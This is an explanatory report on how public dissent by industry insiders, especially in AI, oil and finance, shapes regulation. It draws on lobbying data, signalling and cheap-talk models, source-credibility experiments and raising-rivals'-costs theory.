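# Public dissent by investors and executives as a force in technology regulation

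## How industries speak to lawmakers, and who counts as a dissenter

An industry's political strategy is the mix of positions, lobbying, campaign money and public messages its companies use to try to shape the rules that bind them. Companies that compete hard for customers often share a strategy, because a tax or safety rule usually affects all of them and because lawmakers find a united industry harder to overrule than a divided one. Public dissent is open opposition to that strategy by someone who holds, or has held, a stake or senior post in the industry. For example, John O'Farrell, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, attacked the political spending of AI investors in *We Can’t Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy* (2026). Oil, banking, tobacco and social media have had dissenters too. Most of the well-known cases are American, so the institutions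 described below are mainly American.

### The instruments

The oldest way for an industry to speak to lawmakers is through a trade association, which companies in the industry fund to represent them jointly. An association spreads the cost of lobbying among its members and can claim to speak for the whole sector. It also lets a company support an unpopular position without attaching its own name to it.

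Companies lobby directly as well. The US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 defines lobbying as spoken or written communication with certain officials in Congress or the executive branch, on a client's behalf, about federal legislation, rules, policy or nominations. The Act excludes speeches and articles addressed to the public, so an investor's newspaper essay is not legally lobbying. Hye Young You's *Three Essays on Lobbying* (2014) reports that federal lobbying spending in 2012 was $3.3 billion, with over 12,000 registered lobbyists. It also reports that interest groups spent about $5 billion on lobbying in the 2005–2006 election cycle, while their political action committees gave candidates $372 million.

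That comparison predates the super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Super PACs grew out of the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United*, which permitted unlimited corporate and union spending on elections, and a related case, *SpeechNow*. They must report their donors, but the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, notes in *Super PACs in Federal Elections* that the original source of the money is not always made public. Groups that spend on elections without disclosing their donors are called "dark money" groups.

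The campaign-finance reform group Campaign Legal Center, in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), counted over $180 million given by AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and dark money groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. The total doesn't represent a single industry position. It combines money from OpenAI, Anthropic and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and Bond and McDaniel (2026), in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, traced the spending to competing visions within the industry.

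Expert testimony influences officials by informing them. Congressional committees invite executives and engineers to hearings, and agencies collect written evidence on the rules they propose. Officials depend on this information because regulated companies often understand their products best. Legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for the advantage that well-resourced participants gain by submitting large volumes of technical material.

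Federal preemption occurs when a national law overrides state laws on the same subject, under the clause of the US Constitution that makes federal law supreme. According to the Congressional Research Service's primer *Federal Preemption* (2023), a federal statute can preempt state law explicitly or by implication. Preemption is more a goal of lobbying than a tool, but it works like a tool because it determines which level of government decides. A national law can set a floor, above which states may be stricter, or a ceiling, which they may not exceed. An industry that wins a low ceiling in Congress no longer has to lobby each state against stricter rules.

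### Where each instrument works

The tools industries use to influence regulation vary in usefulness from stage to stage. Super PACs matter most before there is a bill, when a problem has to get onto the agenda, because they affect who wins office and which issues candidates think are safe to raise. Campaign Legal Center argues that such spending, or its absence, can decide who is able to mount a viable campaign. In April 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* reported that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC for the AI industry. The article discussed the donation in the context of Silicon Valley's effort to fend off a growing "patchwork" of state rules.

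It can be hard to say what a company's position is, because the company and its senior people can use different means of influence at the same time. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, noted that OpenAI's top strategist called the state-by-state route "reverse federalism", while OpenAI's president was helping to fund a super PAC that wanted to preempt the states.

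While a bill is being drafted, companies seek access to the people writing it, many of them young congressional aides who cover a wide range of subjects. Shaw's *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (June 2026) describes a trip to Austin by a dozen such aides, some of whom worked for the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force. They met executives and lobbyists from companies including Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung, which were lobbying Congress to preempt state AI rules. The trip is evidence that the companies had access to the aides, but it doesn't establish that they got any particular sentence into the bill.

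Political scientists disagree about what lobbying does between drafting and the vote. The scholar You sorts the theories into three groups. Some scholars see lobbying as an exchange in which interest groups in effect buy votes. Others think it transmits information, with groups selectively revealing what they know to persuade legislators. A more recent theory treats lobbying as a subsidy to legislators who already agree, with the lobbyist acting as something like extra staff. If lobbying is mostly exchange, an executive's critical speech should change little unless money moves with it. If it is mostly information, one knowledgeable insider who contradicts an industry association could do real damage to its case. If it is mostly subsidy, a dissenter is useful chiefly to lawmakers who already wanted the rule but needed expertise or political cover.

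You's model concerns who pays for lobbying. A favourable law benefits every company in the industry, including those that did nothing to get it, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. In the model, the larger companies and the trade associations do a disproportionate share of the lobbying before the vote. The problem gets worse when companies have similar market shares, or when a bill leaves many of its benefits unspecified. It seems to follow that a large company's withdrawal from the joint effort hurts it much more than a small one's, whatever either says in public.

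Hye Young You analysed more than 633,000 US lobbying reports and found that almost half of the lobbying on specific bills from 1998 to 2012 happened after Congress had passed them. Many laws give only a vague framework and leave an agency to fill in the details, and companies that didn't lobby before the vote can still bargain for their share of the benefits. Lobbying after passage targets agencies more often than lobbying before it, and companies use their own staff for it more than outside firms.

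Industries can also comment publicly on proposed federal rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency generally publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments from anyone, and must consider them before it issues the final version. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI and extracted the sources they cited. At equal length, comments from trade associations contained about 1.7 times as many citations as comments from individual businesses, and over three times as many legal sources. Universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as much as businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations may divide the work, with companies submitting looser comments and associations supplying the legal sources.

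They also conclude that public comments alone are an unlikely route to information capture, since businesses did not flood agencies with technical literature. That is reasonable, but citations are a narrow measure, because a company's most valuable knowledge is often unpublished and private meetings produce no citations to count. Comments also do not necessarily change a rule. In a study of 854 federal rules that Tran and colleagues discuss, Love found that about two-thirds of the agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text.

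Regulatory capture means regulation that serves the regulated firms, or some of them, instead of the public. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has warned that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself prove capture. Likewise, a rule that matches what a dissenter asked for may have been planned before the dissenter spoke.

### What public dissent is, and what it isn't

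In this report, public dissent means openly opposing an industry's shared position on how the law should treat it. Companies often disagree with their industry without dissenting in this sense. A chemical company that asks an agency for two more years to refit one plant is lobbying for itself, as is a software company that wants a clause to favour its own product. An executive who loses an argument in a trade association's boardroom and then keeps quiet hasn't dissented publicly either, even if the argument had some effect.

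A dissenter can have any motive. A company that backs a strict rule because the rule will hurt its competitors more is still a dissenter, though whether to trust it is a separate question. Dissenters can also want less regulation, although in the cases people remember they usually want more.

Dissent also differs from whistleblowing. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to an authority or the public, and whom the law may protect from reprisal. Many dissenters allege nothing illegal, but argue that lawful conduct should be outlawed or that their industry should accept a law it is fighting. An employee who releases internal documents and then uses them to argue for new legislation is doing both.

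### Who dissents, and what they risk

Dissenters differ in what they can know and in what speaking may cost them.

| Dissenter | What they know | What they stand to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Serving chief executive | The company's plans, forecasts and lobbying positions | The board's confidence, the job, goodwill among peers |
| Former executive | How the company took decisions, up to the day of leaving | Remaining shares, future posts, old friendships |
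| Venture capital partner | The plans of many young companies, and often where investors' political money goes | Access to founders and co-investors, a share of the fund's profits |
| Public shareholder | Mainly what the company publishes, plus talks with management | Some of the value of the holding |
| Whole company | Its own costs of compliance, and the association's internal debates | Allies, joint services, influence over the common position |
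| Employee | Technical detail, documents, daily practice | Salary, shares not yet earned, references |

Executives owe legal duties to their company, so a serving chief executive who asks for costly rules will normally explain that the rules are good for the company in the long run. That explanation protects the executive but gives others a reason to be suspicious. But a serving chief executive also speaks for the company, as John Browne did in a 1997 speech when, as head of the oil company BP, he broke with most of the industry on climate change.

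Former executives are freer to speak, but their knowledge becomes outdated, and in AI this can happen within months. Some have also signed non-disparagement agreements, which forbid them to criticise a company, often in exchange for pay or shares. Public shareholders are the hardest to classify. A pension fund with holdings in thousands of companies may lose on an oil stock and gain elsewhere if a climate rule passes, so a fund that supports the rule may not be arguing against its own interest. Employees tend to have the most specific knowledge and the least money to fall back on. A rich former partner in an investment fund risks a larger sum, but losing it would probably affect their comfort much less.

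### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the standard terms for these choices in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and argue for change, which he called voice. Customers usually choose exit, while members of a political party or a family usually choose voice. Loyalty is an attachment that makes people slower to leave, which gives voice time to work.

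A credible threat of exit strengthens voice, because managers listen more closely to a member who might leave. But if exit is too easy, it can weaken voice, since the people who care most about quality are often the first to go. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway. When its service got worse, the customers who minded most sent their goods by road. The railway could cover its losses with public money, so their departure didn't force it to improve, and it had lost its most demanding critics.

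If the members who object most to a trade association's line on climate or AI leave, those who remain may agree more than before. But members who object and never leave may be easy to ignore. Hirschman discussed officials in the Johnson administration who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in their posts. Colleagues gave them the role of official doubter, and once everybody knew they wouldn't resign, it was easy to discount what they said.

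Hirschman later revised part of this account in an article that shares the book's title, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. He wrote that he had underrated voice by treating exit as generally costless and voice as typically costly. Taking part in a public argument can be a benefit in itself, so the effort people put into speaking out is an imperfect guide to how much they sacrificed.

*Taking Voice Seriously*, an article published after the book's fiftieth anniversary in 2020, also revises the book's account of the threat of exit. It argues that leaders respond to unhappy members who can leave with little loss and to those who cannot leave at all. People who cannot leave have reason to organise, and their complaints show leaders where they went too far. Leaders are less responsive to members who can leave only at a substantial loss. If that is right, the last case fits an AI company's employees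 rather well, since they can resign but would lose shares they haven't yet earned.

Hirschman's scheme explains why a dissenter might leave or speak, and when the organisation will listen. It explains less about lawmakers, who have to judge the quarrel from outside. With lawmakers, the questions are what makes them believe a dissenter, who may be sincere, resentful or seeking an advantage over rivals, and what makes dissent change rules. Lawmakers can entirely believe a dissenter and alter nothing, and a company whose motives nobody trusts can still shift a vote by taking its money elsewhere.

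## Why people believe an insider who argues against the industry

When a chief executive contradicts the industry's trade association, a legislator usually can't check who is right, and both sides may have reasons to distort the truth. Economists and political scientists have worked out what a careful listener should conclude in such a dispute, and psychologists have tested what ordinary people actually conclude. Much of this work concerns statements against interest, which are claims that would harm the speaker if people believed them and acted on them.

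### How much talk can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a well-informed sender who gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call the message cheap talk because sending it doesn't directly affect either party's payoff. When the two want somewhat different things, the sender can't credibly report exactly what it knows, and can at most name a range that contains the truth.

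Suppose a technology's danger lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A legislator wants a rule exactly as strict as the danger, and a company wants it 0.1 less strict. If the legislator took the company's figure at face value, the company would report 0.1 below the truth. The legislator would learn to add 0.1 back, the company would lower its figure further, and soon the figures would be useless. But the company can still credibly say "below 0.7" or "above 0.7". The legislator responds with the middle of the range, a rule of 0.35 or 0.85. At a danger of exactly 0.7, the company would like a rule of 0.6, which is equally far from both. It prefers the 0.35 rule when the danger is lower and the 0.85 rule when it is higher, so it has no reason to lie.

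The company admits high danger only when the danger is in the top 0.3 of the scale and gives reassurance across the other 0.7, so the legislator learns more from an admission than from reassurance. If the company wanted a rule 0.25 or more below the one the legislator wants, the legislator would learn nothing from what it said. Crawford and Sobel found, under some further assumptions, that the listener learns more when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

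Randall Calvert (1985), writing in the *Journal of Politics*, showed that a rational decision maker can do better with a biased adviser than a neutral one, even when biased advice is no easier to get. A biased adviser's usual advice is not very informative, but advice against the bias can be enough to reverse a decision. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the argument to foreign policy. When an adviser who normally favours a course of action recommends against it, a leader gets a warning that a neutral adviser couldn't give.

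### A worked example

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30% chance that the public needs a certain safety rule. Industry insiders endorse such rules 20% of the time when the public needs them and 2% of the time when it doesn't, and otherwise oppose them. These numbers are invented, but they fit the common view that insiders rarely ask for regulation.

Suppose a legislator considers 1,000 proposed rules. The public needs 300 of them, and insiders endorse 60 of those. Insiders also endorse 14 of the 700 rules the public doesn't need. An endorsed rule therefore has a 60 in 74 chance of being needed, or about 81%. Insiders oppose the other 926 rules, 240 of which the public needs, so opposition lowers the chance only from 30% to about 26%. A legislator who votes for a rule only if it is more likely than not to be needed would switch from no to yes after an endorsement, but would vote no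 with or without the opposition.

The same arithmetic works for other speakers. In each row of the table the legislator starts at 30%.

| Speaker | Endorses a necessary rule | Endorses an unnecessary rule | Belief after endorsement | Belief after opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry insider | 20% | 2% | 81% | 26% |
| Insider whose company might gain from the rule | 20% | 10% | 46% | 28% |
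| Campaign group that backs most rules | 95% | 80% | 34% | 10% |

The campaign group is the opposite of the insider. Its support for a safety rule barely matters, but a legislator should take notice if it opposes one. The middle row shows how quickly an endorsement becomes less persuasive when the speaker has something to gain from it.

The 81% figure holds only if the legislator knows the two rates at least roughly, insiders' endorsements track whether the public needs the rule, and the legislator hears from one insider who wasn't chosen for holding a convenient view. The last assumption fails easily. If supporters of the rule can search among 50 insiders who make up their minds independently, they will find at least one who endorses it about 64% of the time if the rule is unnecessary, and almost always if it is necessary. Hearing that somebody in the industry supports the rule should then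 raise the legislator's belief that it is necessary only to about 40%.

People also have to consult the right source to learn from an insider's dissent. In the experiment *Audi Alteram Partem*, subjects chose between two sources with opposite biases. Each source told the truth when it knew the answer and otherwise gave the answer it preferred, so a source that gave the other answer must have known it was true. By the rules of probability, people should usually consult the source that shares their leaning, because only that source could prove them wrong by contradicting them. For a legislator who doubts that a rule is necessary, that source is the industry. But subjects often chose whichever source was more reliable overall, even when it was less useful to them. In another experiment, presented at Caltech's *Ulric B. and Evelyn L. Bray Social Sciences Seminar*, the most common mistake was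 to choose the source that leaned towards the subject's prior view when the other source was the right choice.

### What cost adds

The result in the worked example depends heavily on the 2%. Insiders might rarely endorse unnecessary rules because they would lose too much by doing so. If so, an endorsement is a costly signal, an act that informs others because someone who didn't mean it would lose too much by doing it.

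The idea comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which analyzes hiring when employers can't see how able an applicant is. In its best-known example, able workers are worth 2 to an employer and less able workers are worth 1. Each unit of schooling takes effort equivalent to 1 in wages for a less able worker and half that for an able one. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with a certain amount of schooling and 1 to everyone else. If they require between 1 and 2 units, the effort outweighs the extra wage for less able workers but not for able ones, so only able workers get the schooling. Employers can then use schooling to tell the two groups apart, even if it teaches nothing.

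An executive's sacrifice is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere person would be less willing to make it. This makes dissent harder to interpret than it first seems, because an executive who loses friends and future board seats over a speech would lose them whether or not the speech was sincere. Sincere and insincere speakers differ in what they gain. Someone who believes that a rule will prevent a disaster gains something they value by speaking out, but so does someone who wants public office or enjoys the attention. Legislators would do better to ask whether an insincere person would also have benefited from the same act than to ask how much the speaker suffered.

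### Nixon and China

Richard Nixon was a firm anti-communist in the 1950s and 1960s, but as president he opened relations with communist China in the early 1970s. The saying "only Nixon could go to China" means that a dovish president would have looked soft for doing the same. *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (Cukierman and Tommasi, 1998) presents a formal model of this idea. Its other examples include Menachem Begin, the hawkish Israeli prime minister who returned the Sinai peninsula to Egypt, and Carlos Menem, whose Peronist government in Argentina carried out free-market reforms.

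In the model, the best policy for everyone depends on outside circumstances, which the government can observe but voters can't. The government's preferred policy depends on those circumstances and on quarrels inside the ruling party. Voters see only the government's proposal, so when it surprises them, they have to guess whether a change in circumstances or a party quarrel caused it.

A simplified version shows how voters make this guess. Policies lie on a line, with right-wing ones at the positive end. The left-wing party usually sits at −1 and the right-wing party at +1, and each proposes the policy it now prefers. If circumstances and party quarrels vary equally, voters should attribute half of any surprise to circumstances. A proposal of +2 from the right-wing party is a surprise of 1, so voters infer that circumstances have moved by 0.5. The same proposal from the left-wing party is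 a surprise of 3, so they infer a move of 1.5.

In the full model, the government also cares about re-election. Cukierman and Tommasi found that right-wing parties are more likely to carry out moderately right-wing policies, while left-wing parties are more likely to carry out extreme right-wing ones. They concluded that credibility depends on the combination of policymaker and policy. The effect is strongest when the change is large and rare, needs majority approval, and shows results only after the vote.

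Safety regulation often fits those conditions. Cukierman and Tommasi stress that a president's proposal is more than talk because it commits the government to a policy. An executive's newspaper article doesn't commit the company to anything, but the audience still has to guess what has changed. A legislator listening to a former oil or AI executive has to decide how much of the unexpected position reflects the danger and how much reflects a firing, a religious conversion or a planned run for office.

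*Why Only Nixon Could Go to China* (Cowen and Sutter 1998) explains the same pattern differently. Some disputes are about information, so everyone would agree if they knew the facts, and others are about values. Politicians know which kind a dispute is, but voters don't. When a right-wing president adopts a left-wing policy, voters learn that the issue was about information. If that carries over to industry, an oil executive who backs limits on carbon emissions gives people who dislike regulation a reason to think the dispute isn't only about attitudes toward regulation.

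### What the experiments found

Psychologists tested these ideas before economists formalised most of them. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966) compared a criminal and a prosecutor as advocates on law enforcement. The criminal was persuasive when arguing for stronger law enforcement. This result still appears in textbooks, including a chapter on persuasion in Rozenberg Quarterly.

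Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) had subjects read a political candidate's speech against a company that was polluting a river. Some learned that the candidate had business ties or was addressing the company's supporters, and others that the candidate was an environmentalist or was addressing environmentalists. Subjects found the speech less biased and more convincing when the candidate's background or audience had led them to expect support for the company. Listeners may suspect that a speaker's position has limited what the speaker knows, or that it has made the speaker unwilling to say what they know. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken distinguished between these suspicions, and a speaker who defies expectations weakens both.

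The most detailed political test is Berinsky's *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2015), which examined the false rumour that President Obama's 2010 health reform would make elderly patients discuss euthanasia with government officials. In May 2010, Adam Berinsky surveyed 1,701 American adults online. A control group read nothing, a second group read a news story containing the rumour, and three other groups read the story with a correction from doctors' and pensioners' organisations. For one of these three groups, the correction ended with a quotation from a Republican senator rejecting the rumour, and for another, with one from a Democratic congressman. Everyone then said whether they believed the rumour.

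| Share who rejected the rumour | Everyone | Attentive readers | Same attentive readers, about a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read nothing | 50% | 57% | 57% |
| Rumour only | 45% | 46% | 43% |
| Non-partisan correction | 57% | 60% | 51% |
| Correction with Republican | 58% | 69% | 58% |
| Correction with Democrat | 54% | 60% | 53% |

Among attentive readers, the 55% who passed two checks on whether they were reading the questions, the Republican quotation did best. It also did best among Democrats, so party loyalty can't be the whole explanation. But its nine-point lead over the non-partisan correction only approached statistical significance, and its equal lead over the Democratic quotation was not significant. Among all respondents, the three corrections were about equally effective. The evidence that corrections helped at first is stronger than the evidence that an unlikely source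 helped more.

The effect also faded within a week, by which time people who had read the Republican's correction were about as likely to reject the rumour as people who had read nothing. *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) had found that distrust of a source fades too. Subjects at first discounted material from untrustworthy sources, but accepted more of it as they forgot who had said what. Both results suggest that an insider's advantage over the industry's ordinary spokespeople is greatest soon after the speech.

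Climate change offers a closer parallel to industry dissent. In *Correcting misinformation about climate change* (2018), Benegal and Scruggs had participants read an article in which a Republican politician denied the scientific consensus. Some then read a correction attributed to scientists, Democrats or Republicans. Their 2018 account in The Monkey Cage, a political science blog, describes a pilot with 970 people and a main study with 1,338, all recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Republican correctors were the most persuasive overall. On whether climate change is serious, they moved Republicans and independents by up to 15% more than scientists did. Democrats also agreed more after a Republican's correction than after a Democrat's.

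Benegal and Scruggs suggest that a Republican who breaks with the party on climate change is more persuasive because this is rare and may be politically damaging. They cite Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman who lost a 2010 primary after calling for action on climate change. In *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019) gave 1,850 people an appeal about climate change and attributed it to different sources. Attributing it to Republican or military leaders could strengthen the appeal.

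Later work was less encouraging. *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (2021) tested corrections on COVID-19, climate change and vaccines. Corrections that cited a scientific consensus did no better than plain ones, even when politicians from the reader's own party endorsed them. Endorsements from the other party made the corrections less credible. The study compared each message with a good plain correction, which is a harder test than comparing it with misinformation alone. But it wasn't designed to test people who speak against their interests, so it is stronger evidence against partisan messengers in general than against dissenters.

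### Warnings from inside AI companies

AI seems a good subject for testing why people believe insiders who argue against their industry, because AI executives and employees have warned the public about their own products for years. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risks, found that just under half of US adults could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive people. People who can't assess the technology themselves have more reason to consider how credible the speaker is.

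Nobody seems to have tested how people respond to the same warning about AI when it comes from an AI chief executive, an employee, a scientist or a campaigner. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) comes fairly close. It randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four passages, including one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, one by the academic Stuart Russell, and a news article that didn't mention catastrophic risk. Because the passages also differ in argument and style, comparing readers' reactions can't isolate the effect of being an insider. Other researchers have tested the wording of warnings. *Every recommendation has been stress-tested. Here's how*, Safe to Say's guide to AI messaging, describes a British randomised trial with 3,467 people in March 2026. The descriptions of AI's harms that worried people most weren't necessarily the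 ones that made them willing to act.

It's also unclear whether a warning from an AI chief executive is against the executive's interest. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), the former technology executive Steve Dowling called such warnings partly fundraising, because a technology that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful, which attracts investors. The consultant Paul Keary said that some executives see the warnings as genuine concern. Axios also cited an NBC News poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively, and several chief executives privately said they feared a movement to ban it. The same warning may therefore attract investors and alienate voters. A request for a specific binding rule is easier to interpret, because the company would have to obey the rule itself.

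### Cost, knowledge, consistency and corroboration

A dissenter can be credible because they lose something by speaking, know the industry from the inside, have held their view for a long time, or have other evidence to support it. Any of these can be true without the others.

Insiders are less likely to endorse a rule they think is unnecessary if doing so requires a sacrifice. The sacrifice is therefore evidence that they are sincere, but even a sincere insider who gives up a lot can make an inaccurate forecast.

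An insider's endorsement is evidence that a rule is needed because the insider knows things the public doesn't. Suppose an investor knows no more than a newspaper reader, and so endorses 5% of rules whether or not the public needs them. A legislator who thought there was a 30% chance that a rule was needed should still think so after the investor endorses it, however much the investor gave up to do so. An engineer who ran the safety tests deserves more weight on those tests, but perhaps not on how a rule would affect employment.

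Consistency matters both before and after the break with the industry. Someone who defended the industry for twenty years surprises people more by criticising it, and in Cukierman and Tommasi's model a bigger surprise implies a bigger change in circumstances. After the break, a dissenter who keeps the same view through a new job, a market crash and a change of government looks less like someone with a passing grudge. A lifelong critic is also consistent, but people learn little from each new criticism, as with the campaign group in the table.

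Corroboration lets a legislator rely less on the speaker's character. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* separates cheap talk from verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but can't lie. An internal test report is close to verifiable disclosure, so a legislator can believe it while distrusting the person who provided it, though that person may have left something out. A second insider also helps, and in the worked example two independent endorsements raise the legislator's belief to about 98%. The second endorsement adds much less if that insider is only repeating the first, or if both left after the same office quarrel.

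### From survey respondents to legislators

The experiments apply better to the general public than to legislators. Most participants read one short text online and saw no reply to it. A legislator hears the dissenter and then the trade association, often several times over months. In a hearing, a legislator can ask how the dissenter knows something, and staff can call the dissenter's former colleagues. Repeated contact could make legislators better than survey respondents at spotting a self-interested dissenter, but it could also make them trust the association's lobbyists, whom they have known longer.

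Evidence about political parties may not apply to industries. Republican voters who listen to a Republican on climate change may be responding partly to one of their own, and few legislators would see a venture capitalist that way. The results among Democrats in the health and climate studies suggest that shared identity isn't necessary, but they come from modest samples of people paid small sums to answer questions.

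Research on officials mostly measures their views. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys of local officials from 2022 and 2023, and an earlier survey by Horowitz and Khan covered 690 local officials. These surveys can show whether officials favour regulation, but not whose arguments would change their minds.

Believing a claim also differs from supporting a law. Among Berinsky's attentive readers, 42% of those who read only the rumour supported the health reform, compared with 48% of those who also read the Republican's correction, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Legislators face pressure from donors, party leaders and voters. If some already wanted a rule and lacked only political cover, an insider's dissent could help them act without changing their beliefs, and an experiment that measures beliefs would not detect that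 effect.

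## When dissent is also a business strategy

The worked example of 1,000 proposed rules assumed that insiders endorse unnecessary rules only 2% of the time. That is plausible for a company that would pay for a rule and get nothing back. But a rule can hurt a company's competitors more than it hurts the company. If companies in that position endorse 10% of unnecessary rules and still 20% of necessary ones, 70 of the 130 rules they endorse are unnecessary. Their endorsement therefore raised the legislator's belief that a rule is necessary to only about 46% in the earlier table, rather than 81%.

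The 46% may be slightly too low. A company that would profit from a rule should be readier to endorse it whether or not the public needs it. If profit adds eight points to both of the original rates, they become 28% and 10%, and belief rises to about 55%. A legislator who can't tell whether the company would profit, and considers both possibilities equally likely, should end up at about 63%. It is therefore worth finding out how a company could gain from a rule.

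### Why a company might ask for regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Governments can legally coerce people and companies cannot, and Stigler thought companies would most want to use that power to keep out new rivals. A cash subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it, while a licence or quota keeps them out. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not approved a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

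Few scholars now accept the claim in its strong form. An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's view that a rule can improve health or safety and still weaken competition. Large drug companies can afford to prove a new drug safe more easily than small ones can, and many small banks closed after the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010. Stigler's own data also show that big companies don't always win. When the US government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, while the largest got 3.8%.

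Stigler mostly wrote about industries acting together, but *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why a single company might want a rule its competitors oppose. The rule may burden them more than it burdens the company. Unlike driving competitors out with low prices, backing such a rule doesn't require the company to lose money first, and it gains even if the competitors survive, because they produce less and the market price rises. Salop and Scheffman note that a mandatory product standard might exclude rivals at almost no cost to the company behind it.

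In their model, one dominant company faces many small ones, and a costly rule pays if it raises the market price by more than it raises the dominant company's average cost. With the dominant company's output held constant, the price rise is

ΔP = ΔMC ÷ (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εₛ)),

where ΔMC is the increase in the small companies' cost of making one more unit, σ is the dominant company's market share, and ε and εₛ measure how strongly customers and small companies respond to price. Suppose the dominant company has half the market, ε is 0.5 and εₛ is 2. If a rule adds $3 to the small companies' unit cost, the price rises by $2. If the rule adds only $1 to the dominant company's own cost, it earns $1 more on every unit. But if customers are much quicker to leave, with ε at 4, the price rises by only 60 cents and the same rule loses the company money. The strategy therefore suits products that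 people keep buying when prices go up, such as cigarettes.

A company can't easily ask a legislature to hurt its competitors, so it needs a public reason. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) names this pattern after two groups that support laws closing bars on Sundays. Baptists support the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they sell illegal alcohol when the bars are shut. Yandle, an economist, had reviewed proposed federal rules in the 1970s, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He found that industry representatives sometimes worried he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules.

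In Yandle's story, bootleggers profit from bans on Sunday liquor sales but can stay silent because Baptists make the moral case for them. A company whose public dissent also serves its business plays both roles. It may believe its own argument, but a listener who knows about its commercial interest will want other evidence.

### Fixed costs and size thresholds

Complying with a rule often costs large and small companies about the same, because each needs lawyers, audits and a reporting system. A rule that costs every company $20 million a year would take 0.2% of revenue from a company with $10 billion in revenue, and 40% from one with $50 million. Legislators can respond by exempting small companies or by making the cost proportional to size.

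| Annual revenue | $20 million for everyone | $20 million, but exempt below $500 million | Cost proportional to revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% | 0% | 0.2% |
| $400 million | 5% | 0% | 0.2% |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| $10 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The threshold protects the start-up completely, but the largest company keeps its advantage over the company with $600 million. A company whose revenue reaches $500 million also suddenly owes 4% of it, and may prefer to stop growing or sell itself to a larger competitor. A large company that accepts a threshold gives up its advantage over the smallest firms but not over its nearest rivals. This is relevant to critics' charge that AI companies asking for binding rules are seeking regulatory capture.

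A fixed cost doesn't raise the cost of the next unit, so it doesn't raise prices in the way the $3 did. Instead, it makes some companies close and discourages others from starting. Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that earlier theory concentrated on variable costs, so economists have studied the effect of fixed costs less, although critics of safety rules usually have fixed costs in mind.

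### Companies that backed climate rules

In 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill to cap carbon emissions and let companies trade emission permits. The aluminium producer Alcoa supported the bill, while its competitor Noranda threatened to move to Mexico if it became law. Alcoa had long-term hydroelectric contracts covering nearly 70% of its smelting. Noranda had one smelter, in Missouri, and bought its electricity from a utility that ran almost entirely on coal.

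The political scientist Amanda Kennard used the bill in *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020) to test whether competition explains such splits. In her basic model, two companies sell the same product, and regulation raises their unit costs by different amounts. Regulation increases a company's profit only if it adds less than half as much to that company's unit cost as to its competitor's. Suppose each company starts with a profit of 11.1 and a rule adds 1 to the competitor's unit cost. If the rule adds a third as much to the first company's unit cost, that company's profit rises to 11.9 and the competitor's falls to 7.7. If it adds two thirds as much, the first company's profit falls to 10.4, so a small cost advantage doesn't give a company a reason to ask for regulation.

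Kennard then looked at US-listed companies, counting as supporters those that both reported lobbying and publicly backed the bill. She estimated competitors' costs from how much the electricity where they were based depended on coal. A company whose competitors faced costs one standard deviation above the average was about 70% more likely than the base rate to lobby in favour. A company's own costs, estimated the same way, made little difference. These are correlations, and the location of a head office is a rough guide to where a company uses its power, but the pattern is hard to explain if companies considered only their own costs.

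Kennard's clearest case is the energy company Xcel. It opposed a renewable energy requirement that Colorado voters approved in 2004, then found that the requirement hurt its competitors' older gas plants more than it hurt Xcel. In 2007, it joined the successful campaign for a stricter requirement.

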